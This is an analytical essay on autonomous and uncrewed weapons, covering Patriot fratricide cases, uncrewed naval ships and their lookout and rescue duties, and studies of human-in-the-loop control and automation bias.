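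The Defense Science Board was puzzled that no one had permanently fixed Mode 4's poor performance. *Machine Failing* attributes such delays to the way the Pentagon buys software. The contractor, Raytheon, wrote the Patriot's software in a fixed sequence of stages, and soldiers tried it only near the end, when changing the basic design would have been slow and expensive. Engineers could meet every written requirement and still deliver a system that its users could not supervise.

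The competing theory of "normal accidents" is that some failures are inevitable in systems whose parts interact quickly and in complicated ways. This explains the F/A-18 shootdown fairly well if ghost tracks caused it. It fits the Tornado shootdown less well, because testers had already identified the risk that a Patriot would mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile.

The Tornado case also comes close to meeting the test from the fictional cases, that people die although the machine worked as designed and nobody wished them harm. The Patriot's software applied its criteria as written, and the crew obeyed their rules. But the case is not purely one of misrecognition, because part of the cause was a broken transponder on the aircraft. The Patriot could not distinguish an aircraft with a broken transponder from a missile that never had one.

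### The people a Patriot is there to protect

People have also died because a Patriot did not fire. In the last days of the 1991 war, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* reports that Army investigators found a timing error in the software, which made it track missiles less precisely the longer the computer ran without a restart. Technicians knew about the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long. Better recognition of people would not have prevented this failure.

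More than nine times as many people died at Dhahran as in the two aircraft of 2003, which shows how deadly a missed interception can be. In the 2003 war, the Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counts eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and reports that none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

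After the F/A-18 incident, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask for permission. The restriction effectively took the Patriots out of the war. There were no more mistaken launches, and luckily Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. If the war had gone differently, the restriction could have led to more deaths than it prevented.

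Hawley thinks automatic operation is necessary against a large salvo of missiles, which would overwhelm human operators, but he objects to the Army's habit of using it where many friendly aircraft were flying. The Army later added more oversight of decisions to fire and taught crews to question the software's labels. But in 2017 Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script.

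### One war, several error rates

Nobody disputes that Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, but the error rate depends heavily on what one divides by.

| What is counted | Errors | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagements by US Patriot units, from Hawley | 2 | 11 | 18% |
| Engagements, with the F-16 incident included, from *Machine Failing* | 3 | 12 | 25% |
| Coalition sorties, from the Defense Science Board | 2 | about 41,000 | about 1 in 20,500 |

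The 25% figure is the least useful for judging the weapon because it counts the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot was attacked and did not fire. The other two rates both describe the same events fairly. A pilot might accept one chance in 20,500, but a commander would not accept a weapon that killed people on his own side in nearly one launch in five.

Both can be true because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, much as civilian vehicles outnumbered military ones on the invented road. The system went wrong even less often per opportunity than the sortie figure suggests. About 60 Patriot units were in the region, and the Defense Science Board estimates that their radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. A failure far too rare to appear in an ordinary test could therefore be almost certain to happen during the war.

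The published figures do not show how often a Patriot labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile but the crew held fire or the label changed in time. A count of these near misses would help show whether the operators were a good safeguard that failed twice or a poor one that was seldom needed. *Machine Failing* does report that pilots feared flying in airspace that Patriots were watching, because the radars locked on to them so often.

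### Who gets an inquiry

Much is known about these shootings in large part because the victims were airmen of the two main coalition powers. The British board had the Tornado's data recorder and wreckage, and witness statements from both countries. Even so, the American boards' reports and the full Defense Science Board report are classified, and the findings on White's death came out on a Friday evening in December 2004.

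If a weapon misidentified a family's truck as a military vehicle and killed them, their deaths would be unlikely to get such an inquiry. There would be no data recorder, and investigators might have no access to the army that fired. They may be able to identify the weapon's model from fragments, but not the setting it was in. The publicly known cases therefore probably overrepresent allied soldiers relative to civilians.

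Public lists of incidents can introduce new errors. The AI Incident Database's *Patriot Missile System Misclassified US Navy Aircraft* attributes the Patriot that killed White to the US Navy, but Army units fired it. Anyone using such entries to count accidents by service or weapon type would need to check each one against the original inquiry.

The Patriot cases also show how much evidence it takes to establish that a weapon chose its own target. A Patriot battery has an automatic mode, so an autonomous attack is always possible. Hawley, a well-informed witness, claims that one happened on 2 April 2003, but the official summary describes a human order. The matter remains uncertain even after several inquiries into a weapon that the United States owns and operates. A report that a drone can attack without an operator is therefore weak evidence that it did so on a particular day. An investigator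 would need to know the drone's operating mode and what people had approved before the strike, preferably from the weapon's records.

Without such details, human decisions can also be mistaken for machine errors. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that the Navy inquiry found that the captain had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it.

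Calculating an overall accident rate for autonomous weapons would require a count of every time armies had activated them, including periods when nothing came near, and armies do not publish one. The Patriot figures come from about a month of one war. The rate could be very different for a battery guarding an empty stretch of sea or a loitering munition over a town.

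## What is lost when a ship, aircraft or spacecraft has no crew?

The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado in 2003 thought a missile was about to hit them. An uncrewed battery could have waited and risked only equipment. But taking people off a weapon also removes anyone who might look out of a window, answer a radio call or doubt what a screen shows. How much that matters depends on what a crew does besides steering, and on how well a remote operator or software can do it.

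| Job | Remote operator | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a lookout | Yes, while the link carries good pictures and sound | Well for ships, less reliably for a swimmer or a raft |
| Hail a stranger | Yes, by radio or loudspeaker | Can send a standard warning, but may misread an unusual reply |
| Notice what no sensor was set to find | Only if a camera or microphone happens to record it | Poorly |
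| Override faulty software | Only while the link and the controls work | A separate, simpler system can catch faults its designers foresaw |
| Refuse an order | Yes | Only orders its designers told it to refuse |
| Rescue survivors | Partly | Can report a position or stop nearby, if it detects them |

Hailing is the easiest of these jobs to do remotely. A warship that meets an unidentified boat can call it by radio, then by loudspeaker, and then fire a flare. An operator a thousand miles away can do the same if the uncrewed vessel has the equipment. Understanding the answer is harder. A fisherman with no radio may hold up a tangled net to explain why he isn't moving, and a person watching would probably understand.

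Strangers may also climb aboard. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute warns that adversaries will keep seizing uncrewed vessels, and mentions that specialists found sensitive camera equipment missing. Because there is no crew to warn off boarders, designers may want an automatic defence, which would have to distinguish thieves from castaways.

Sailors also notice things nobody asked them to look for. *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, a running account of an uncrewed ship published by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, calls reliability without people aboard "the new hardest problem". The agency means machinery, but sensors need care too. A sailor wipes salt off a camera lens, while software may mistake the blurred picture for an empty sea. Engineers can program a check for dirty lenses, but not for a problem nobody has thought of.

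A well-known story of a crew member resisting a captain comes from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. Vadim Orlov, an officer aboard, later recalled that the captain ordered his men to ready a nuclear torpedo and that another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped to calm him. Other veterans dispute parts of this. If Orlov is right, Arkhipov may have prevented a nuclear attack, but the danger also came from a man aboard, an exhausted captain who feared that war had begun. A remote operator could object as Arkhipov did and would have less reason to panic.

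### Who keeps the lookout?

Rule 5 of the 1972 collision regulations, the traffic rules of the sea, requires every vessel to keep "a proper look-out by sight and hearing" at all times and to use every other available means that suits the conditions. The purpose is to assess the situation and the risk of collision. The rule doesn't mention people in the water, but a good lookout is also the person most likely to see them.

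The rules for preventing collisions at sea were written on the assumption that ships have human crews. As MarineLink explains, ships signal their presence and status with lights and sounds, and the people on watch interpret them. On a strict reading, only people can keep the required lookout by sight and hearing, so a vessel with nobody aboard breaks the rule whenever it sails. A more practical reading allows cameras and microphones if software or someone ashore appraises the situation as well as a competent sailor would. Lawyers have not settled which reading is right or how to measure whether an appraisal meets that standard.

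*The Collision Regulations and Autonomous Shipping*, an article by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, describes the same doubt about several other rules. Rule 2 is perhaps the most awkward, because it holds a ship responsible for neglecting any precaution that ordinary seamanship or special circumstances require. A programmer can write down the numbered rules but cannot list every situation that calls for departing from them.

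Some specialists would rather change the law. *Seabots are coming here: should they be treated as vessels?* discusses an American advisory council's proposal to insert the word "manned" into Rule 5, so that only crewed vessels would have to keep a lookout. The council also recommended treating an uncrewed vessel operating autonomously as one that cannot easily manoeuvre, so most crewed vessels would have to keep out of its way in good visibility. This would make clear who must move, but it would put the burden on the people in the other boat, and a family in a drifting dinghy cannot get out of the way.

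A person in the water is also very hard to see. The camera in the earlier example of a standing person would have to be within about 610 metres of a swimmer's head 20 cm across to have a roughly even chance of detecting it. A ship moving at 20 knots travels that distance in about a minute. The camera also covers only a sixtieth of the horizon at a time, and waves may hide the head altogether.

Human lookouts miss swimmers for the same reasons. A sailor without binoculars sees less detail than this camera and gets cold and bored, but can also hear a shout or wonder why an empty lifejacket is floating past. Several cameras, microphones and an alert person ashore might do better than one tired sailor, but a navy would have to test how well that combination detects people in the water, not just how well it avoids other ships.

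### Who picks up the survivors?

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, states must require the master of a ship to assist anyone found at sea in danger of being lost, as far as the master can do so without serious danger to the ship, its crew or its passengers. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* asks how the US Navy's uncrewed craft could carry out this duty at all.

One answer is to treat the remote operator as the master and require only the help that this particular vessel can give. It might relay a distress call, shine a light, drop a raft or stay nearby until a helicopter arrives. The operator would not be at fault for failing to lower a rescue boat if the ship doesn't carry one. The duty may be stricter in one respect, because an operator ashore cannot refuse to send the ship into a storm on the grounds that it would endanger the crew. But the duty depends on somebody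 learning that people need help. If the ship doesn't detect them, it will sail past without anyone having decided to abandon them.

In war, the Second Geneva Convention also requires the parties to a conflict to take all possible measures after each engagement to search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick. The duty falls on the parties rather than on each ship, so a navy could send another vessel or a helicopter. The question of what is possible already arises with submarines, which often have no room for survivors.

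An uncrewed warship makes the question harder because planners decide long before the battle what it will be able to do. If they send it alone, hundreds of miles from any crewed vessel, they limit the possible measures to a radio message. It would be odd if a navy could escape the duty to rescue by buying ships that cannot perform it. A sensible reading would have commanders arrange for rescue before they send the ship, though the convention doesn't say this explicitly.

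In June 2026 an uncrewed US Navy boat rescued the two aviators of a US Army Apache helicopter that had gone down off Oman. According to MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026), the Navy chose the boat, a 7-metre Corsair, because it was close and capable. It carried the men to another spot, where a helicopter hoisted them up. The operation took about two hours.

AFP's *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push* reports that an operator piloted the boat from afar during the rescue. It quotes Bryan Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, who called the boat's role a "surprise" because such boats aren't necessarily equipped for rescue. The case is good evidence that a remote operator can do part of this job, but weaker evidence about survivors who are unconscious or enemies nobody is looking for. The Corsair can carry 454 kg, or about five adults, while a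 sinking warship may leave hundreds of people in the water.

### The US Navy's uncrewed ships

The Navy no longer treats such vessels purely as experiments. Leidos, an American defence company, built Sea Hunter and its successor Seahawk as prototypes. Both are narrow three-hulled ships about 40 metres long. OKDIARIO's *Primera vez, según Leidos* (2026) reports that the Navy transferred Seahawk to its operational fleet on 14 April 2026. Sea Hunter took part in that summer's Rim of the Pacific exercise. ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* (2026) reports that Sea Hunter sailed autonomously more than 2,000 nautical miles from Hawaii to San Diego.

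In October 2026 Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, announced that an uncrewed ship was deploying with the aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* and its escorts. Vincent (2026), in *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*, could not get the Navy to name the ship. Bloomberg's *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) identifies it as Seahawk, citing an unnamed source, and Leidos has announced the same.

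It is less clear whether the ship is armed. Cao told his audience, "Imagine having more guns out there." But The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* reports that Leidos delivered Seahawk without weapons in 2021, mainly to carry surveillance equipment and a sonar, and that the Navy has not released details of its current equipment. Cao may have been describing what such ships could become. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) describes plans for large ones to carry extra missiles and sensors for crewed ships. Another uncrewed vessel, Ranger, test-fired a missile in 2021.

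*Defiant* is designed to go further, but has not yet done so in service. DARPA built the 55-metre ship with no provision for people aboard and wants it to run for up to a year without human intervention. In September 2025 it sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles down the Pacific coast in five days, then practised refuelling with nobody on its deck. Engineers spent the winter making it more reliable. In March 2026 it was in final acceptance trials for its new perception, navigation and machinery-control software. Seapower's *Arc to Power DARPA's No Manning Required Ship Program* (2026), a supplier's press release from November, announces a contract for the ship's power management and electrical systems, so engineers are evidently still changing it.

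The successors will be more numerous. Ceder (2026) reports in *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* that the Navy is buying 30 medium uncrewed ships from three companies, at an average of $40 million per ship, and expects the first by the end of September 2027. Leidos took part in the sea trials but won none of these contracts.

ExecutiveGov's *Top 5 UUV and USV Use Cases at the Navy* (2026) also claims that uncrewed boats linked to the Navy have struck targets inside Iran. A claim this serious needs a better source than an article promoting an industry conference. Even if it is true, it wouldn't show that the boats chose those targets.

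### What went wrong in the tests of 2025

Smaller boats have caused the best-documented accidents. An August 2025 Reuters report by David Jeans described two incidents during Navy tests off California that summer. In July, one drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another hit its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025) describes footage Reuters obtained, in which the moving boat hits a wave just before it rides over the stalled one. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea.

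Weeks earlier, a support boat was towing a BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water. DefenseScoop, which reported the accident soon afterwards, says it happened at about 3:28 p.m. on 23 June in Channel Islands Harbor. The Navy stopped the test and called the Coast Guard and the harbour patrol. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

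Both press reports are therefore credible, because there is video of the collision and two newsrooms reported the capsizing from their own sources. The causes are less certain. The AI Incident Database summarises reports that blame the capsizing on human error and software failures, including failed communication between the boat's own systems and separate autonomy software. Neither boat was attacking anything. A person on the BlackSea vessel might have cut the throttle, or might have been a second casualty.

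The drone's ability to recognise people made no difference to the support-boat captain's safety, because everyone involved already knew he was at the other end of a tow rope. A hold-fire rule, or an equivalent rule for an engine, protects someone only if it can control the faulty part of the machine.

Leidos claims a much better record, with more than 14,000 hours of safe autonomous operation across its vessels and software. Suppose this means no serious accident in that time. If accidents happen at random at a rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of none in *T* hours is *e*^(−*λT*), which falls to 5% when *λT* is about 3. The record is therefore hard to reconcile with a rate above three accidents per 14,000 hours, or about one for every 194 days of operation.

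The true rate may be far lower than this upper limit. But 30 ships sailing continuously at that limit would have a serious accident about every six and a half days, so the record is not enough to show that a large fleet would be safe. It is even weaker evidence about the 30 ships on order, which other companies will build, and it does not show how often the software overlooks a swimmer.

### Aircraft that wait for permission

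A pilot who intercepts a silent airliner can fly alongside and look in. Greek F-16 pilots did this in August 2005, when a Helios Airways Boeing 737 approached Athens without answering its radio. They saw the co-pilot slumped in his seat and nobody in the captain's. The cabin had failed to pressurise, and most of those aboard had lost consciousness. The pilots could not save them, and the airliner crashed when it ran out of fuel, but they had found that an airliner that might have been hijacked was full of people in trouble. An uncrewed aircraft with a good camera could send the same picture to the ground, but someone would have to decide to look, send the aircraft close enough and understand the picture.

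Most new uncrewed combat aircraft are instead meant to fly with crewed fighters and carry extra missiles or sensors. The US Air Force flew its first two prototypes of this kind in 2025, the YFQ-42A in August and the YFQ-44A in October. Anduril, which makes the YFQ-44A, said that it follows its mission plan and manages its own controls and throttle while an operator supervises. That statement is about flying and doesn't mean the aircraft is allowed to choose what to shoot.

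In December 2025 an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a jet-powered target drone with an air-to-air missile. Boeing, which makes the MQ-28, published an unusually clear account of who did what. The crew of a fighter found and tracked the target and shared the data. The MQ-28 moved into position, with software handling much of the flying, and an operator aboard a crewed radar aircraft then authorised it to fire.

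This was one staged test against a target with nobody aboard, and it doesn't limit what later software may do. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which doesn't necessarily mean that a person must approve each shot.

Removing the pilot matters least in long-range fights. A pilot who fires at a radar track dozens of kilometres away cannot see into the other aircraft, and depends on the same transponders and databases as a person on the ground. More is lost when the task is to find out what a strange aircraft is doing, since a pilot close by may notice a slumped figure inside without having been told to look for one.

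### What is real in orbit?

No fleet of armed, uncrewed spacecraft like those in fiction is publicly known to be in orbit. The best-known uncrewed military spacecraft is the X-37B, a small American spaceplane that began its eighth mission in August 2025. The US Space Force said the mission would test laser communications and a navigation sensor, and has never announced any weapon aboard. The closest historical case is Salyut 3, a Soviet military space station armed with a cannon. By most accounts, the Soviet Union fired the cannon by remote control in January 1975, after the crew had gone home.

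In January 2025, President Trump ordered a new missile defence for the United States, including space-based interceptors that would hit enemy missiles in the boost phase, while their rockets are still burning. The order doesn't mention interceptors choosing targets on their own or specify whether a person would approve each shot.

The timing would leave that person very little to do. Suppose a missile burns for 180 seconds and sensors need 45 seconds to detect and track it. An interceptor 500 km away, averaging 5 km a second, needs another 100 seconds to reach it. That leaves 35 seconds for all human decisions. Designers will be under pressure to let the software fire unless somebody stops it.

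A rocket carrying astronauts to orbit produces a hot, bright plume, as does a missile with nobody aboard. The rocket's launch site, its path towards orbit and a public announcement would normally distinguish it from a missile. A defence system could use that information only if its target profile included it or a person had time to supply it.

The closest real case of uncrewed craft endangering people in orbit involved two Starlink internet satellites, operated by the American company SpaceX, rather than weapons. In December 2021 China complained to the UN Secretary-General that its space station, with three astronauts aboard, had moved to avoid one satellite on 1 July and the other on 21 October. The first had descended from about 555 km to about 382 km, near the station's altitude. The second was manoeuvring continuously, and China said it could not predict what the satellite would do next.

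The United States replied in January 2022 that neither approach had met its threshold for an emergency warning, because it had not estimated a significant probability of collision. It said it would have notified China directly if the probability had been significant. It also said it knew of no attempt by China to contact American authorities or the satellites' operator before complaining to the UN.

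Both accounts could be true. A station's controllers may reasonably move three people out of the way of an object whose plans they don't know, even if the other side has calculated that there is little danger. China gave no collision probability, so outsiders cannot easily judge how close either encounter came to a collision. Neither encounter included the equivalent of a radio call between two ships. A satellite has nobody aboard to answer one, but its operators on the ground can share its planned movements and staff a telephone, which would cost much less than a crew.

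### Can a machine afford to wait?

The strongest reason to remove crews is to keep them from being killed. Cao said that without uncrewed underwater vehicles, the Navy could not have cleared Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz while the area remained contested. The vehicles protected people both by removing the mines and by keeping sailors away from them.

Removing the crew may also protect the people a weapon might hit. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that a machine can act conservatively when it is unsure of a target because it doesn't need to protect itself. To see how large the effect could be, suppose a boat with five people in it speeds towards a warship with a crew of 100. The chance that the boat is attacking is *q*, and an attack will kill everyone on the ship unless it is stopped.

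If the warship holds its fire, the expected number of deaths among its crew is 100*q*. If it fires, the expected number of innocent deaths in the boat is 5(1 − *q*). The second number is smaller when *q* exceeds 5/105, or about 4.8%, so a captain could be right to fire at a boat that is 95% likely to be harmless. If the ship has no crew, holding fire leads to no deaths at any value of *q*.

The advantage shrinks when other people depend on the machine for protection. Suppose the uncrewed ship is guarding a carrier with 5,000 people aboard, and its loss would give the enemy a 2% chance of killing them all. Holding fire again results in 100*q* expected deaths, the same as if the ship had a crew of 100. The same would be true of an uncrewed Patriot battery protecting a barracks from a missile. Arkin's argument therefore applies better to a scout or a decoy than to an escort.

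Waiting to see what a stranger does also requires commanders who are willing to lose the machine. They can more easily risk a vessel that costs a few thousand dollars than a $40 million ship with secret equipment and perhaps missiles aboard, especially if the enemy might capture it. American policy already provides for defending such ships. Under the 2023 directive, some supervised autonomous weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels are exempt from special senior review. The exemption covers targeting equipment, not people, but an approaching boat may have people aboard.

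The machine Arkin describes will therefore wait only if somebody writes that into its orders and software. Testing this behaviour also takes time, and the programmes have little of it. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Retools its Unmanned Programs for Speed* (2025) quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, telling the services that "our major risk is risk-avoidance" in drone development. He wanted them to drop "self-imposed restrictions". His complaint about slow purchasing has some merit, because delay can also harm sailors if it leaves them doing work that a machine could do.

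The Navy has kept changing its plans while trying to speed up. It merged two programmes for uncrewed ships into one in 2025. Defense Daily's *Navy Changes MUSV Plans Again, Cancelling MASC* reports that the Navy then cancelled that programme in favour of a "marketplace" of competing designs. It chose seven companies for sea trials in late May 2026 and awarded contracts for 30 ships four months later. Four months may be enough to learn whether a ship can hold a course and avoid a tanker, but it is a short time to find out how the ship responds to a raft, a boarder or a fisherman who doesn't answer the radio.

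The equipment for a second look, including extra cameras, microphones, a loudspeaker and a life raft, would probably add little to the price of a $40 million ship. Slowing down to use it is a bigger problem, because a ship that stops for every doubtful object arrives late and may lose its place in a carrier group. Navies that want the benefit Arkin argues for would have to accept that delay and the occasional loss of a ship that waited too long.

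## Does a human in the loop prevent these deaths?

Suppose security staff use image-recognition software to look for threats, and it flags an unarmed man. Someone checks the video, sees that his hands are empty, and nothing more happens. Wood and Rebera use an example like this to show what a person in the loop can add. If the same software controlled an autonomous weapon out of its operator's radio range, nobody could call the weapon back, and the error could kill him.

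People can draw on facts that no target profile contains. In the ICRC's truck example, an officer might know that the army had ordered a village to evacuate that morning, and so expect families on the road. The officer could use this fact without anyone having foreseen that it would matter or built a sensor for it. An operator can also doubt a picture without being able to explain why, and ask for another look. Wood and Rebera call this capacity practical judgment, and think that character and experience develop it.

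Courts and commanders can also hold a person responsible for a strike, which they cannot do with a weapon. An officer who expects to answer for a strike has a reason to check it first. But the person blamed may have had little real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone", because the operator takes the blame when the system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

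### What the operator has to do

Someone who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on is in the loop but hardly controls anything. The organisation Article 36 began promoting the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 partly to rule out such arrangements. In a 2016 paper for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote that this control requires a predictable and reliable weapon, and a user with accurate information about how it works, where it will operate and what the attack should achieve. It also requires that people can act in time and that somebody is accountable.

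The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that people have meaningful control over a system only if its behaviour responds to the morally relevant facts and at least one person involved understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. A weapon that would hit a truck whether it carried soldiers or children fails this test, unless its users make sure that no truck carrying children can come within range.

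The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" doesn't require an operator to watch each shot. On the usual reading, people can exercise this judgment by choosing the weapon, the place, the time and the rules for its use, as long as they understand how the weapon will behave there. A crew that switched on a Phalanx gun after checking the surrounding sea could meet the standard without seeing the missile the gun destroyed. The standard also doesn't specify how long an operator must look at a picture or how sure they must be.

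The UN expert group has since moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to Hepworth and colleagues. They would prefer "meaningful human command", because they think "control" assumes simple machines and a supervisor who micromanages them. Many Western armies practise mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose and limits of an operation and trusts subordinates to decide the rest. This works because a lieutenant told to stop enemy supplies knows the purpose of the order, and can let a truckload of families pass without asking. A weapon's target profile does not include that purpose. Hepworth and colleagues partly accept this difficulty, judging that machines can follow several principles of mission command only in some contexts.

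### A second look at the same picture

An operator can save someone only with the right information, enough time, the authority to stop the attack and a working link to the weapon, whatever the operator's role is called.

Information is the hardest of these to supply, because an operator who has only the weapon's sensor picture cannot see anyone the sensor did not pick up. Suppose a weapon's software evaluates 100 occupied sites. Somebody is visible from above at 60 of them, and everyone is under a roof at the other 40. The software detects people at 54 of the 60 and at none of the 40, so it would allow attacks on 46 occupied sites. An operator studying the same pictures notices people at four of the six sites where the software missed someone visible. Attacks would still go ahead on 42 occupied sites.

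Suppose the operator also has a report from someone who watched the doors all morning, and it shows people at half of the 40 roofed sites. The number of occupied sites attacked falls to 22. In this example, adding the report spares five times as many occupied sites as adding the operator did. An army that puts a person in the loop with only the drone's camera feed gets little of the benefit, even though it accepts most of the delay.

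### One minute for each decision

If one operator approves attacks for 20 drones, and each drone sends three requests an hour, the operator has 60 requests an hour to review. That leaves one minute for each decision, with no time to rest or ask a colleague.

Even that minute is an optimistic estimate, because requests don't arrive evenly. If they come at random, three or more will arrive in about 8% of minutes, or nearly five times an hour, and the later ones will have to wait. When every review takes the same time *s* and the operator is busy for a share *ρ* of the hour, the average wait before a review begins is *sρ* / [2(1 − *ρ*)]. The last column below shows how far a person would walk during that wait at 1.4 metres a second.

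| Time spent on each request | Share of the hour spent reviewing | Average wait | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 50% | 15 seconds | 21 metres |
| 45 seconds | 75% | 68 seconds | 95 metres |
| 54 seconds | 90% | 4 minutes | 340 metres |
| 60 seconds | 100% | Grows without limit | No limit |

If the drone's request for approval contains a still image, someone who was well outside the blast area when the image was taken may be beside the target by the time the operator approves the attack. A live picture avoids that problem, but the target may have left by then. To shorten the queue of requests, the operator has to spend less time looking at each picture.

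Armies already use software to reduce the number of people who handle each target. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report that 20 people using Maven, an American system that helps find targets, matched a cell of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If both groups handled the same number of targets, each person now deals with 100 times as many. Much of the reduction in staff probably comes from software doing the searching and copying, so people don't necessarily give each target a hundredth of the thought they did before. But far fewer people are in a position to notice that something is wrong.

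Wood and Rebera suggest that commanders treat human judgment as a finite resource. A sensible commander might therefore have the software handle easy cases and send only doubtful ones to a person. That would help with a blurred figure near a tank, but not with a family inside a truck that matches the target profile perfectly, because the software would count the truck as an easy case.

### Authority to stop, and a link to stop with

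If an operator notices a child but needs a senior officer's permission to call off the attack, the permission may come too late. The operator must also be willing to stop the attack. An operator who vetoes a strike on a real missile launcher may face an inquiry if the launcher later kills soldiers, whereas one who lets a doubtful strike proceed has followed the system's recommendation.

Kahn and colleagues point to research showing that people blame others less for harm that comes from doing nothing than for the same harm from an action. This tendency favors holding fire with a human in the loop, because the weapon doesn't fire if the operator does nothing, but favors letting the weapon fire with a human on the loop, because it fires unless the operator stops it. A hesitant or distracted operator therefore protects civilians better when each attack needs approval, although the same hesitation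 could be fatal for the crew of a ship under missile attack.

Organisations also decide how certain an operator must be before approving an attack. Early reports claimed that Israeli officers spent only seconds checking targets suggested by a system called Lavender, which the army used to search databases of suspected fighters in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think that claim was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, a more attentive operator might have changed little, because an officer ordered to approve every target above a certain score may have no authority to require a higher one.

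The link between operator and weapon can fail because of terrain, a broken radio or enemy jamming. Designers have to choose in advance whether the weapon then aborts its attack or continues. If it aborts, an enemy with a jammer can protect both a tank and the civilians nearby. If it continues, which Wood and colleagues call "last mile targeting", it does so without a human in the loop, and an enemy with a jammer can choose when this happens.

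### Do people accept whatever the machine suggests?

Even an operator with all of this may simply agree with the machine. Researchers call following its suggestions too readily *automation bias*. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is *algorithm aversion*.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested ordinary people in a simulated drone war. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian symbol. One image reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random before they chose whether to fire a missile.

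When the robot disagreed with them, participants changed their answer 58.3% of the time in the first experiment, which had 135 people, and 67.3% of the time in the second, which had 423 people online. Their accuracy in these cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. The robot had told them it could make mistakes. Participants were somewhat more reluctant to abandon a first judgement that the target was civilian, which suggests they took the task seriously.

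Kahn and colleagues got a much milder result when they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or younger, from an earlier survey in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right or wrong.

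In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages understate the bias because they seem to include rounds in which the AI's advice was right. The researchers counted 1,592 rounds, close to the total expected for all easier rounds with AI advice, which is about 1,580 (five rounds for each of 702 people, with AI advice in 45% of them). When the researchers analysed only rounds with wrong AI advice, they estimated that 8.3% of cadets' answers and 18.2% of the public's followed it.

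The study's figures for algorithm aversion, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only when people changed their answer to match it, so someone who was already right when the AI agreed with them appears to count as having rejected good advice. If half the advice was right, the public's figure would mean people rejected about nine in ten good suggestions, which is hard to believe.

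The cadets' training may explain why they resisted bad advice better, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but so may their greater initial skill at the task or the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots became common. The cadets scored 77% in practice rounds, while the public scored 52%, which is close to chance. The researchers adjusted statistically for this difference in skill but couldn't adjust for the gap between the surveys. It is encouraging that the cadets changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of rounds) than when told that testing was still going on (4.6%). The public barely distinguished between the two.

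The two experiments probably had different results largely because of whether people could check the advice. In the easier West Point rounds, every feature the cadets needed for the right answer was at least partly visible, and they had a guide to compare it with. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to go on. An operator who can see a person beside a tank can check the machine's advice, as the cadets could, but one looking at a closed truck or a roof has little to check it against and so little reason to overrule it.

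Other studies support some caution about the most alarming figures. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, though it lists one of the nine twice. Several of the studies that found bias used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. When experts did tasks close to their real work, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent.

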